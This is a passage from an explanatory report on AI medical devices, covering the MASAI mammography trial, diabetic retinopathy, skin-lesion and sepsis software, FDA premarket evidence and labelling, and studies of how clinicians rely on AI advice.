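| 8–9 (intermediate) | One | Hidden until the end of the reading | None |
| 10 (high) | Two | Hidden until the end of the reading | None |
| Top 1% or so | Two | Hidden until the end of the reading | Recall the woman unless the finding is an obvious false alarm |

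*Recalling* a woman means calling her back for more tests. The trial combined two reading orders. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only at the end.

The researchers showed radiologists the score early to "introduce a beneficial bias". They wanted radiologists to be slower to recall women with low scores and more alert when the score was high. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top group, although the instruction was to recall them by default.

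Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a 29% higher rate with AI. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, a reduction of 44.2%. Nearly all of the reduction came from having one radiologist instead of two read most women's mammograms. The trial didn't measure reading time, so the reduction doesn't show that anyone read a mammogram faster.

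An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women had found a smaller gain in detection, about 20%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the software and come to trust it more after seeing which recalled women had cancer. That is plausible, but the trial didn't measure trust, and chance could also explain the difference between the two results.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in January. It counted *interval cancers*, cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the raw numbers as 82 and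 93.

Lund University and ScreenPoint both present this as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. Sensitivity was higher with AI (80.5% versus 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

The rise in sensitivity seems unlikely to come mainly from finding cancers that would never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the number of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not rise. For a Swedish screening programme short of radiologists, this is good evidence for adopting the whole procedure.

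### Why the trial does not validate the US indications

The FDA cleared Transpara 1.7.0, the version used in MASAI, on 2 June 2021, according to Innolitics. The Swedish radiologists and US radiologists could therefore have been using the same software at the same time under different instructions. The US indications cover using Transpara as an aid for a physician interpreting a mammogram, but not using its score to decide how many radiologists read the mammogram. ScreenPoint states that nobody should base decisions about a patient's care solely on Transpara's analysis, and it has no rule that high scores should normally lead to recall.

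In the US, normally only one radiologist reads each exam, so a clinic that copied the Swedish procedure would have no second readings to cut. It would have to add them for the 7.2% of women with a score of 10, which would increase its workload.

The trial had no group in which a single radiologist read every mammogram unaided, so it can't directly show whether one radiologist with AI does better than one alone, which is what a US clinic needs to know. We could infer that if the trial had shown that one radiologist with AI does better than two without it, but most of the women whose cancers were found in the AI group had two radiologists. In the interim analysis, 208 of the 244 cancers detected in that group had a score of 10 and therefore a double reading. For these women, the trial compared two radiologists with AI and two without.

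The trial also can't separate the effects of the risk score, the marks, the instruction to recall and the choice of one or two readers. Even if the marks caused much of the gain, it might not carry over to US use, because the Swedish radiologists saw the marks only after reading the images, whereas the US indications allow radiologists to see them throughout.

The setting also differed. MASAI used ordinary mammograms from one manufacturer's machines, and most women were screened every 18 months or two years. US screening is often annual and widely uses tomosynthesis. Swedish radiologists recalled only about 2% of the women, while in Lehman's US study false alarms alone affected more than 8% of the women without cancer. AI could therefore have a very different effect on false alarms in the US.

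Transpara has changed too, with the FDA clearing version 2.1.0 in November 2024, according to Innolitics' *K241831*. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers, the figures were about equal, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The newer version probably detects cancer at least as well, but a change in the scores could alter how radiologists respond to them.

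In the Korean study AI-STREAM, a single radiologist read each mammogram, which is closer to US practice. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 systematic review. The review calculates an average for AI-STREAM, MASAI and a second Swedish trial, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists, but advises against using that average because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

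US centres are using the software as its indications describe. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes an academic centre that introduced Transpara in March 2024. Its ten breast radiologists treated the output as advice and made the final recall decisions themselves. Such a centre can report how often its radiologists agree with the software, but without a comparison group it can't tell how many cancers the radiologists would have found without it.

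PRISM, a randomised trial led by UCLA and UC Davis, should provide the missing comparison by testing whether Transpara helps US radiologists find cancer more accurately and recall fewer women unnecessarily. ScreenPoint was still awaiting the trial's results in April 2026.

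## Devices for clinicians who cannot check the answer themselves

Some makers design AI devices for clinicians who lack the training or the data to repeat the software's judgement. A family doctor, for example, usually can't check the software's reading of a retinal photograph, because she has never learned to grade one, whereas a radiologist who doubts a mark on a mammogram can study the marked place and overrule the software. The labelling for these devices still relies on clinical judgement, so the term must mean something other than checking the answer.

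### Diabetic eye disease in a primary care clinic

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, often before the patient notices any loss of sight. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, is an autonomous device that screens for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy.

According to the FDA's 2018 decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a staff member takes two photographs of each eye with a specific camera, the Topcon NW400. The software checks their quality and returns one of three results, each with its own next step. The 12-month interval comes from CLP's *FDA Clears AI-Based Device to Detect Diabetes-Related Eye Problems*.

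| Result | What the clinic should do |
| --- | --- |
| More than mild retinopathy detected | Refer the patient to an eye care professional immediately |
| More than mild retinopathy not detected | Screen again in 12 months |
| No result | Retest immediately or refer |

The doctor has to use her judgement both before and after the software gives its result. She first has to choose suitable patients, who are adults with diagnosed diabetes, no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and no visual symptoms. A patient with blurred vision is outside the intended use, and a negative result should not reassure the patient or the doctor. The doctor also has to remember that the software does not check for glaucoma or any other eye disease. Afterwards, she has to make sure that the patient understands the referral.

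IDx tested the device on 900 people at 10 primary care sites. The operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. Specialists at a reading centre graded a separate, more detailed set of images without seeing the software's results. The comparison covered 819 people:

| | Software positive | Software negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 198 people with more than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 |
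| 621 people without it | 65 | 556 |

Sensitivity was 87.4% (95% confidence interval 81.9% to 92.9%), above the target of 85%, though the interval extends below that target. Specificity was 89.5%. Another 35 people had no usable grading from the reading centre. On the deliberately pessimistic assumption that all of them had the disease, sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* gives almost the same accuracy for a later version of the device.

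The software detected everyone with retinopathy at level 43 or above on the standard severity scale, where "more than mild" begins at level 35. Most of the people it missed therefore had less advanced disease. However, it missed 3 of the 19 people whose cross-sectional scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina, which can threaten sharp vision.

In the trial, 73% of positive results were correct. The company had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, who are more likely to have the disease. At a clinic where one patient in ten has it, only about half the positive results would be correct.

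Patients whose photographs the software cannot grade may still have retinopathy. Of the 38 people in this group, 10 had more than mild retinopathy, about the same proportion as among everyone else. A clinic that sent such patients home would miss the disease in about a quarter of them.

### Skin lesions that already look suspicious

DermaSensor leaves more of the decision to the doctor. The handheld device shines white light into a mole or other skin lesion, measures the light that scatters back and checks it for patterns typical of cancer. The doctor can see the lesion but can't interpret the scattered light.

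The FDA authorised DermaSensor in January 2024 for physicians who are not dermatologists. According to Innolitics' *DermaSensor*, the device is for patients aged 40 and over with a lesion the doctor already suspects is melanoma or one of the two other common skin cancers. The result helps the doctor decide whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist. The device is not meant for lesions that have already been biopsied, or for lesions on the palms, soles or ears, among other places.

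The agency defines these devices partly by the user's training. In a March 2026 final order, the FDA (2026) moved two older kinds of skin-cancer device from class III to class II, under a new category for physicians "trained in the diagnosis and management of skin cancer". DermaSensor's category is for physicians without that training.

The doctor has to suspect a lesion before scanning it, because the device also flags most harmless ones. In data from its development, it flagged about two-thirds of the lesions that doctors had not thought worth a biopsy. A doctor who scanned every mole on a healthy patient would get many false alarms.

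The device displays either "Investigate Further", with a score from 1 to 10, or "Monitor". According to Dermatology Times' *FDA Clears DermaSensor Device for Skin Cancer Detection*, "Investigate Further" means that the doctor should refer the patient, and "Monitor" means that there is no immediate need to. In the main trial, 30 primary care physicians assessed 1,579 suspicious lesions without seeing the device's results, and every lesion then had a biopsy.

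| | Device alone | Physicians alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity (224 high-risk lesions) | 95.5% | 83.0% |
| Specificity (1,355 low-risk lesions) | 20.7% | 54.2% |

About 14% of the lesions were high-risk, meaning cancers or severely abnormal moles. The share was 17% among those marked "Investigate Further", so a positive result adds very little to the doctor's existing suspicion. It was 3.4% among those marked "Monitor", so a negative result is more informative, but the device gave one for fewer than one lesion in five.

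A positive result should therefore change nothing for a doctor who was already going to refer the patient, but it matters more to one who was inclined to wait. In a study of 108 physicians looking at photographs of lesions, seeing the device's output raised their sensitivity from 82.0% to 91.4% and lowered their specificity from 44.2% to 32.4%. If those changes held for 1,000 lesions like the ones in the main trial, doctors would refer about 13 more high-risk lesions and about 100 more harmless ones. The extra referrals may benefit patients with cancer, but they could lengthen the wait for everyone else. An earlier skin device left the market because its specificity of 10% led to unnecessary biopsies, according to Dermatology Times' *AI-Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care*.

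The score looks more useful than the result alone. In the trial, 61% of lesions with a score of 10 were high-risk, compared with fewer than 5% of those with a score of 1 or 2. But the score often changed when physicians scanned a lesion twice. Even a score of 10 came up again only 62.5% of the time, and agreement was below 37.5% for scores of 1 to 8, so a doctor shouldn't read much into the difference between a 3 and a 5.

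A "Monitor" result also often changes between scans. In a small study of 64 lesions, when one scan gave that result, the other agreed only 46% of the time. Melanomas and severely abnormal moles, the most dangerous group, made up 48 of the 224 high-risk lesions but 6 of the 10 that the device missed. "Monitor" can reasonably support a doctor who had only a weak suspicion and plans to look again, but it is a poor reason to cancel a referral for a mole that worries her.

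### A sepsis score that arrives once

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The hospital doctors who use Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore software are trained to diagnose sepsis, but they can't reproduce the software's calculation, which runs up to 22 measurements from the patient's record through 1,000 decision trees.

The FDA (2024) authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore in April 2024 for patients whose doctor suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. According to the decision summary in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, the doctor orders the score like a laboratory test, and the software waits for the 12 measurements it requires. If any are still missing after three and a half hours, it displays "No Result". Otherwise, it gives a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that the patient has sepsis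 or will develop it within 24 hours.

The software does not update that score. A patient who scores low at 8 p.m. and deteriorates at midnight needs a new assessment, regardless of the score in her record. The score is also not meant for judging whether treatment is working.

The software assigns each score to one of four bands. Prenosis checked the bands against the judgement of three physicians who reviewed each patient's records afterwards:

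| Band | Score | Wording | Patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0 to 12.2 | "Sepsis unlikely" | 7 of 232 (3%) |
| Medium | 12.2 to 30.6 | "Sepsis possible" | 20 of 157 (13%) |
| High | 30.6 to 87.2 | "Sepsis likely" | 101 of 276 (37%) |
| Very high | 87.2 to 100 | "Sepsis very likely" | 23 of 33 (70%) |

The wording for the high band is misleading, since almost two-thirds of the patients in it did not have sepsis. The score is also easy to misread, and the FDA warns in its summary that a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis.

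The boundary between low and medium is not a good threshold for treatment either. Prenosis set it so that about half of the patients without sepsis would score above it, to match the proportion of such patients who already receive antibiotics soon after a blood culture. In the validation study, 59% of patients without sepsis scored above the low band. A hospital that treated everyone above the boundary would give many patients antibiotics for a condition they don't have.

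*FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* (Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues) gives a likelihood ratio for each of the score's four bands: 0.1 for low, 0.5 for medium, 2.1 for high and 8.3 for very high. The ratios show how far a result should shift a doctor's prior estimate. If a doctor puts the chance of sepsis at 20% before seeing the score, a low result reduces it to about 2%, a high result raises it to about 34%, and a very high result raises it to about 67%.

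This calculation works only if the doctor's estimate and the score rest on different evidence, and often they don't. The indications state that the score should not be the "sole basis" for deciding that a patient has sepsis or is at risk of it, and that doctors should combine it with other laboratory findings and their clinical assessment. But the score already includes temperature, heart rate, blood pressure, white-cell count and several other blood tests. A doctor who treats a fever as further evidence on top of a high score counts the fever twice. A better addition would be evidence the software never received, such as an infected wound or a chest X-ray showing pneumonia.

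The screen lists which measurements raised or lowered the score, but this doesn't let the doctor check the result. In the summary's sample screen, a slightly raised white-cell count appears among the factors that decreased the risk, though doctors normally see a raised count as a sign of infection. There may be a good statistical reason for this, given the patient's other values, but nobody at the bedside could distinguish that from an error.

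The FDA recognised overreliance as one of the device's risks. Unlike the rules for triage software, the special controls require some explanation next to the result, including how to interpret it. The labelling must include the statement about the "sole basis", but the rules don't specifically require it on the screen.

A newer product also automates the choice of which patients to assess. The FDA cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device on 30 April 2026, with Sepsis ImmunoScore as its predicate. According to Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*, it monitors the records of adult patients throughout their stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, and displays "Sepsis Risk High" when it detects a worrying pattern. The flag carries the same "sole basis" warning.

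The newer device carries the same warning as Sepsis ImmunoScore, but a doctor using Sepsis ImmunoScore already suspects sepsis and has her own reasons to weigh against the score. The newer device's flag may be her first indication of the problem. In that device's validation study, about 3% of patients had sepsis and only 11.7% of flags were correct. It makes sense for a doctor to examine a flagged patient, but she would usually be wrong to conclude from the flag that the patient has sepsis.

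### When the clinician and the device disagree

The three De Novo devices leave the clinician with very different amounts of discretion.

| | LumineticsCore | DermaSensor | Sepsis ImmunoScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the clinician act on the result alone? | Yes, to refer or rescreen | No | No |
| What else she needs | A suitable patient and usable photographs | Her own examination and the patient's history | Other tests and her own assessment |
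| What a positive result leads to | Referral to an eye care professional | Usually referral to a dermatologist | No fixed action |
| What a negative result leads to | Another test in 12 months | No fixed action; the doctor decides | No fixed action |

The indications and listed limitations contain no general rule for cases where the doctor disagrees with the software. With LumineticsCore, a family doctor rarely disagrees about the retina itself, because she has no reading of her own. But she may have other reasons to worry, such as a patient who mentions a new dark spot in his vision. That symptom puts the patient outside the intended use, so the doctor should refer him even if the software has found nothing.

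Doctors use DermaSensor only on lesions they already find suspicious, so every "Monitor" result contradicts the doctor's suspicion to some extent. The summary states that the device is not intended to replace clinical decision making, which suggests that the doctor may refer the patient anyway. For patients with darker skin, for whom there are few data on melanoma, it states that the decision to refer suspicious pigmented lesions should rest mainly on the doctor's own concern.

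Doctors sometimes abandon a correct first opinion after seeing a device's result. In one study, 77 physicians decided whether to refer lesions, then decided again after seeing the device's results. For malignant lesions, they changed 248 decisions from not referring to referring, and 49 from a correct referral to no referral. The device therefore helped about five times as often as it harmed in these cases.

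For Sepsis ImmunoScore, the warning against sole reliance means that a doctor can't settle a disagreement by the score alone, but it doesn't establish that her own view should prevail. The safest course is to take the more worrying assessment seriously without treating it as proven. If the doctor is worried but the score is low, the seven patients in the low band who had sepsis are a reason to keep investigating. If the score is high but she isn't worried, she can easily examine the patient again.

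### Better access and hidden errors

The best argument for these devices is that many patients would otherwise get no expert assessment. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, agency official Malvina Eydelman said that about half of patients with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year (Retinal Physician, *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*). For those patients, software that finds 87% of cases in a clinic they already visit is a large improvement on no examination. Requiring an eye doctor to confirm every result would remove most of that benefit.

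The benefit depends on whether patients who test positive then see an eye doctor, which the accuracy figures from the pivotal trial don't measure. Suppose 100 patients at a clinic have more than mild retinopathy, and eye doctors already find it in the 50 who have yearly exams. If the clinic tests the other 50, the software will flag about 44. If all 44 go to their appointments, eye doctors will find 94 cases instead of 50. If only half go, they will find 72.

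Now suppose the clinic tests all 100 patients and the software replaces the annual eye examination. The software flags 87. If half of them attend their referral appointments, eye doctors find about 44 cases, fewer than before the clinic had the software. Patients who skip annual examinations may well skip referrals too, so a clinic needs to book the appointments and follow up with patients who miss them.

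The main argument against such devices is that nobody present can catch certain errors. The software missed retinopathy in 25 trial participants, and a family doctor would not be able to see it either. In ordinary practice, such patients would go home with advice to return in a year.

The FDA considered this risk acceptable because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so later tests offer further chances to find it, and because patients should see an eye care professional every year anyway. The second reason is weak for the patients who would benefit most from the device, because they don't make those yearly visits.

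The first reason is better, but it has a limit. When IDx repeatedly tested 24 people with different operators and cameras, the software gave the same answer 99.6% of the time. This consistency suggests that a second test on an unchanged eye would often repeat the first test's mistake. Next year's test is more likely to find the disease if it has become worse.

Monitoring results across many patients can reveal errors that are invisible in a single patient. For sepsis software, the FDA requires manufacturers to monitor performance in real use and to have procedures for telling users how well the device is working. The 2018 special controls for retinal software contain no such requirement, even though users of that software are less able to notice its mistakes. A clinic could do some of this monitoring itself by sending a random sample of patients with negative results to an eye doctor each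 year.

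## What labels and premarket tests show about accuracy in clinicians' hands

Before selling an AI device, a company can test how often the software is right, how often clinicians are right when they use it, and whether they can operate it without dangerous mistakes. Good results on one of these tests don't guarantee good results on the others. OsteoDetect, for example, found a larger share of wrist fractures by itself than clinicians did with its help.

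The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes what the agency hopes to see from device makers. Guidance is advice, so a company may take another approach that meets the law.

### Three kinds of test

A *standalone test* measures the software's accuracy without a clinician. The company runs the software on patient data that weren't used to develop it and compares each output with a reference standard, the best available answer to whether the patient has the disease. The FDA also wants to know whether the company tested the same version it plans to sell, because a developer who adjusted the software after seeing the test results could make it look more accurate than it is.

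In a *reader study*, clinicians interpret cases with and without the software, and the company compares their accuracy. The comparison can show whether they ignore correct output or copy the software's mistakes. According to the FDA's draft, reader studies are usually the main evidence for software that helps clinicians interpret medical images.

*Human factors testing* checks for mistakes in operating or understanding the device. It focuses on *critical tasks*, the steps where a mistake could seriously harm someone. Testers watch typical users work with the finished product and can ask them what they understood. For example, a tester could show doctors a Sepsis ImmunoScore of 20 and ask what it means. Some might answer "a 20% chance of sepsis", a mistake the FDA warns about in the device's public summary.

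Such a test shows whether users can follow an instruction, which is easier to establish than whether they will keep following it. A neurologist under observation may open the full scan before making any decision, as ContaCT's indications require, but later act on the phone preview alone on a busy night.

### Which devices need which test

The main accuracy test depends on what the clinician is supposed to do with the output.

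| Type of device | Main test | Clinicians' part in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triage software, such as ContaCT | Accuracy of the software alone and its effect on triage | None required as readers |
| Detection and diagnosis aids, such as OsteoDetect | Accuracy of the software alone, plus a reader study | They read with and without the software |
| Autonomous devices, such as IDx-DR | Accuracy of the device's result in the intended setting | Clinic staff operate the device |
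| Measuring software, such as icobrain | Whether repeated measurements agree | Often none |
| Risk scores, such as Sepsis ImmunoScore | Whether the score matches patients' diagnoses or later outcomes | They may supply the reference diagnosis |

Human factors testing can apply to any of these types, because it depends on whether the device has critical tasks. It could be especially informative for triage software. The FDA was concerned that doctors would diagnose from stroke programs' alerts, and testing the algorithm on stored scans can't show whether they do.

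The table describes usual practice, and a company may do more. For example, DermaSensor's maker tested the device alone on lesions and also studied physicians who saw its output. For generative AI devices, the FDA (2026) has raised the idea of combining benchmarking with "clinical confirmation" before sale.

### How a reader study works

In Imagen's study of OsteoDetect, 24 clinicians read the same 200 wrist cases twice, once unaided and once with the software's output available as they read. The two readings were at least a month apart, which gave the clinicians time to forget the cases. There were 89 cases with a fracture of the radius and 111 without, which we calculated from the totals for all the clinicians together in the FDA's decision summary.

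On average, a clinician missed about 22 or 23 of the 89 fractures without the software and 17 or 18 with it. False alarms on the 111 other wrists fell from about 12 to about 10. The same clinicians read the same wrists both times, so better readers or easier cases can't explain the improvement.

Finding five more fractures per clinician, with slightly fewer false alarms, is a worthwhile gain. But that is an average, and the gain may vary widely between readers. OsteoDetect's intended users include family doctors and radiologists, and the software could help family doctors a great deal but radiologists hardly at all. In its draft, the FDA recommends analysing results by users' skill where relevant.

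### What a reader study leaves out

Almost 45% of the wrists in Imagen's study had a fracture. Including so many lets a company test clinicians on the same number of fractures with fewer cases. If only one wrist in ten had been broken, each clinician would have needed to read 890 cases twice to see 89 fractures.

However, the mix of cases affects how likely a positive reading is to be correct. In the study, about 88% of the fractures that clinicians reported with the software's help were real. If only one wrist in ten had a fracture and clinicians were just as accurate, about 51% would be real. Their accuracy might also change, because clinicians who seldom see a fracture may stop expecting one.

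Reader studies also usually take place outside the clinic, without waiting patients or interruptions. Their results don't necessarily overstate how much the software helps in practice, because a tired doctor at the end of a night shift may gain more from a box around a fracture than a well-rested study participant would.

A single pass through 200 cases is also too short to show how clinicians read X-rays once they are used to a device. In Imagen's standalone test, about 24 out of 25 "NOT DETECTED" messages were correct, and the share would be higher where fractures are rarer. A doctor who has seen hundreds of correct messages may look less carefully at the original X-rays. To measure this, a company would have to test the same doctors again after months of ordinary use.

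Clinicians in practice also sometimes find out whether they were right. The FDA recommends hiding the reference answers from the people interpreting the output in a study, since knowing them would spoil the test. Feedback on real cases could teach doctors where the software fails, but it can also mislead them. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists could soon learn which of the women they recalled had cancer, but a cancer that both they and the software had missed might not be found for two years. Early feedback could therefore make the software seem better than it was.

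OsteoDetect's reader study is therefore good evidence that the software can help clinicians find fractures, but much weaker evidence of how many extra fractures a particular emergency department will find by using it.

### How much the public summaries disclose

Many devices' public summaries don't contain enough information for even this kind of analysis. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined the summaries of 691 devices the FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023.

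| Information in the summary | Devices |
| --- | --- |
| Study design | 368 (53.3%) |
| Sample size | 323 (46.7%) |
| Whether the data were retrospective or prospective | 305 (44.1%) |
| Sensitivity | 166 (24.0%) |
| Study sites | 127 (18.4%) |
| Results by subgroup, such as sex or age | 60 (8.7%) |
| Positive predictive value | 43 (6.2%) |
| Demographic characteristics of the participants | 31 (4.5%) |
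| User error as a possible risk | 30 (4.3%) |

The paper's abstract gives 385 as the number of devices without a sample size, but the results section gives 368, which matches the stated percentage. The abstract also reports randomised trials for six devices, or 1.6%, but that is a percentage of the 368 devices with a stated study design. Six is 0.9% of all 691 devices.

The FDA's list includes many scanners whose AI reduces noise or positions the patient, so they have no sensitivity for a disease to report. The share of detection software with a published sensitivity is therefore probably higher than 24%. A missing sample size is harder to excuse when the maker tested the device on patient data. Among summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300, the same as the number of scans in ContaCT's test.

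Lin and colleagues did not count reader studies separately from other kinds of comparison, so their figures can't show how many of the 691 devices were tested with clinicians using them before sale. This is what a hospital would most want to know about a device's accuracy in its doctors' hands.

Summaries for 19.3% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards included results by demographic subgroup, compared with 2.5% for earlier devices. But the share with a reported safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

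The indications can be vague even about which patients a device is for. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, analysed 948 indications statements for devices on the FDA's list in November 2024. Of these, 565 (59.6%) did not mention age, and only 22 gave both a lower and an upper age limit in numbers. The rules for device labelling, unlike those for drugs, contain no instructions on age, so they allow a company to leave it out.

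Of the 952 devices on the list, 42 (4.4%) had indications that specifically covered patients under 18. Another 102 had general wording such as "all ages", but none of those listed a clinical trial number that would let an outsider check whether children had taken part. A radiologist reading a ten-year-old's X-ray may therefore be unable to tell from the indications whether the maker tested the software on growing bones.

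### Whether only three devices were tested on patient outcomes

The title of the 2026 paper by Abulibdeh and colleagues states that only three of 1,357 cleared devices were "actually tested on patient outcomes". The team's method supports the narrower claim that only three of the 34 trials it found through the FDA's summary pages had a patient outcome as their main endpoint. In 28 of the others, the main endpoint was accuracy or another indirect measure, and in the remaining three it was a process measure, such as workflow efficiency.

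This method can miss trials that started after clearance, because the maker prepares the summary for the original application. The Houston trial of Viz.AI's stroke software began almost three years after the FDA authorised ContaCT. It recorded deaths and recovery, so it did test the software on patient outcomes in the ordinary sense. But it would not have counted as one of the three even if the team had found it, because its main measure was time to treatment.

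The team did not systematically search for unregistered studies either. It ran an automated search of PubMed, a database of medical papers, for terms such as "mortality", but the main text does not report how many studies that search found. The abstract overcounts prospective trials, describing all 34 as prospective when the paper's own table classes four as retrospective.

Zapotoczny and colleagues found trial numbers for 27 of 952 devices (2.8%), close to the 2.5% in the other count, so a simple counting error is unlikely. But both teams relied on companies to list their trials, and Zapotoczny's team calls that reporting imperfect.

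A more accurate title would have said that the FDA's pages led to only three registered trials with a patient outcome as the main endpoint. The underlying concern still stands, since Lin's team read the summaries themselves and found patient outcomes for only 3 of 691 devices. Public evidence that devices benefit patients seems rare at the time of clearance, though neither count measures how much researchers have added since.

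### What the FDA wants labels to contain

So far, the FDA has tried to improve what users learn about AI devices by issuing advice. The 2024 guiding principles, *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, suggest telling users how to test a device at their own site, how the maker will monitor it and where it has succeeded or failed. They also recommend conveying information through the software's interface, which includes training, displays, alarms and printed labelling.

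In the 2025 draft, the FDA goes into more detail. Its recommended label contents include:

- what the output means and how to use it;
- how much of the work the device automates;
- where the development and test data came from, which patients they covered and how experts established the correct answers;
- accuracy with confidence intervals, both overall and for groups defined by characteristics such as age, sex, disease severity and scanner;
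- known limitations, including rare forms of a disease that were scarce in the training data;
- which settings a hospital can change, and how users can tell which setting is active.

The last item matters because some devices let a hospital set the alert threshold. With a lower threshold, the software misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms. A doctor who works at two hospitals could see identical alerts from the same program and not know that one hospital's are far less reliable.

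The draft also includes an example of a *model card*, a short summary of a device's intended use, its intended users and the evidence that it is safe and effective. The FDA does not require model cards, though they could save clinicians from searching a long manual. A card can mislead clinicians if it gives a predictive value without the proportion of test patients who had the disease, because an alert is less likely to be correct where the disease is rarer.

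The list of label contents has no separate item for how accurate clinicians are when they use the device. The label would include that information if the maker's main study was a reader study. A triage program's label could include everything on the list without any evidence about what doctors do with its alerts.

The guidance is not yet final. In July 2026 the FDA's web page for it still said "Not for implementation". For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the final version on its B-list of documents to publish if resources allowed, along with guidance on what human factors information makers should submit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that on 1 October the agency made the AI guidance a top priority for fiscal 2027. Even the final version would consist mainly of recommendations, although reviewers can ask a company for more information about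 its device.

### What the manuals might add

A manufacturer could fairly object that public summaries are only outlines and that customers receive a much fuller manual. ContaCT's manual, for example, may name the kinds of scan on which the program does badly, though its public summary does not. So Lin's percentages measure what the public can see and probably understate what hospitals receive. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that makers may have run studies they never disclosed.

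The objection applies only where a relevant study exists. Viz.AI had no reader study of ContaCT in 2018, so no manual from that time could have included data on how the software affected doctors' accuracy. A hospital that is still comparing products also can't use unpublished manuals unless it asks each company for a copy.

Nobody seems to have measured how many clinicians read these manuals. The FDA's definition of users includes the administrators who decide how to deploy a device, and a manual could easily stay with them or the IT department. A radiologist who joins the hospital two years later may get only a login and a short demonstration. The agency seems aware of the problem, since in its draft it treats missing or unclear information as a safety risk and recommends showing users the information they need on screen when they need it.

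OsteoDetect's on-screen directions help users find its labelling but don't ensure that they know what it says. A hospital with stroke software could test its on-call doctors' knowledge by asking them which vessels the software covers and checking their answers against the manual.

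## What experiments find about when clinicians follow AI advice

A doctor who knows a device's limits may still accept a wrong answer from it. Researchers measure how often this happens by showing clinicians incorrect AI output and counting how many accept it. They also check whether clinicians disregard correct output. Nearly all of these studies use stored images or written cases, so the clinicians' answers don't affect any patient's care.

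### Two measures of appropriate reliance

How often a clinician agrees with an AI doesn't measure whether she relies on it sensibly, because a clinician who always agrees follows bad advice as well as good. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two better measures in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas. For both measures, the clinician must answer twice, once before seeing the AI's advice and once after.

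| Measure | Cases that count | What it measures | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative AI reliance | First answer wrong, AI right | Share of these that the clinician corrects | 30 of 40, or 75% |
| Relative self-reliance | First answer right, AI wrong | Share of these that the clinician keeps right | 8 of 20, or 40% |

The radiologist in this example is good at accepting the AI's correct advice but poor at rejecting its incorrect advice. If she had always followed the AI, she would have scored 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and always ignoring it would have reversed those scores.

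Overall, the AI helped her, since she gained 30 correct answers and lost 12. If the software had been worse, with 20 chances to correct her and 40 to mislead her, the same habits would have gained her 15 correct answers and lost her 24. So the same degree of reliance can be useful with one device and harmful with another, and researchers who plant many errors in an experiment make the AI more likely to appear harmful.

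Neither measure counts cases in which the clinician and the AI make the same mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a pathology experiment in which the AI's advice sometimes matched a pathologist's wrong estimate of how much of a sample was tumour. The advice then reinforced the error, an effect the researchers called "false confirmation".

The measures also don't work for concurrent reading, because the clinician doesn't give an answer before seeing the AI's advice. Many experiments therefore use cruder measures. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), for example, counts a trainee's answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even though some trainees might have made the same mistake without the AI.

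### Wrong suggestions and experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

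A smaller experiment from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested how false AI marks on brain scans affect readers. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery) on 20 scans, with and without AI. Some of the AI's marks were on harmless variations in the arteries.

| | Least experienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
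| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
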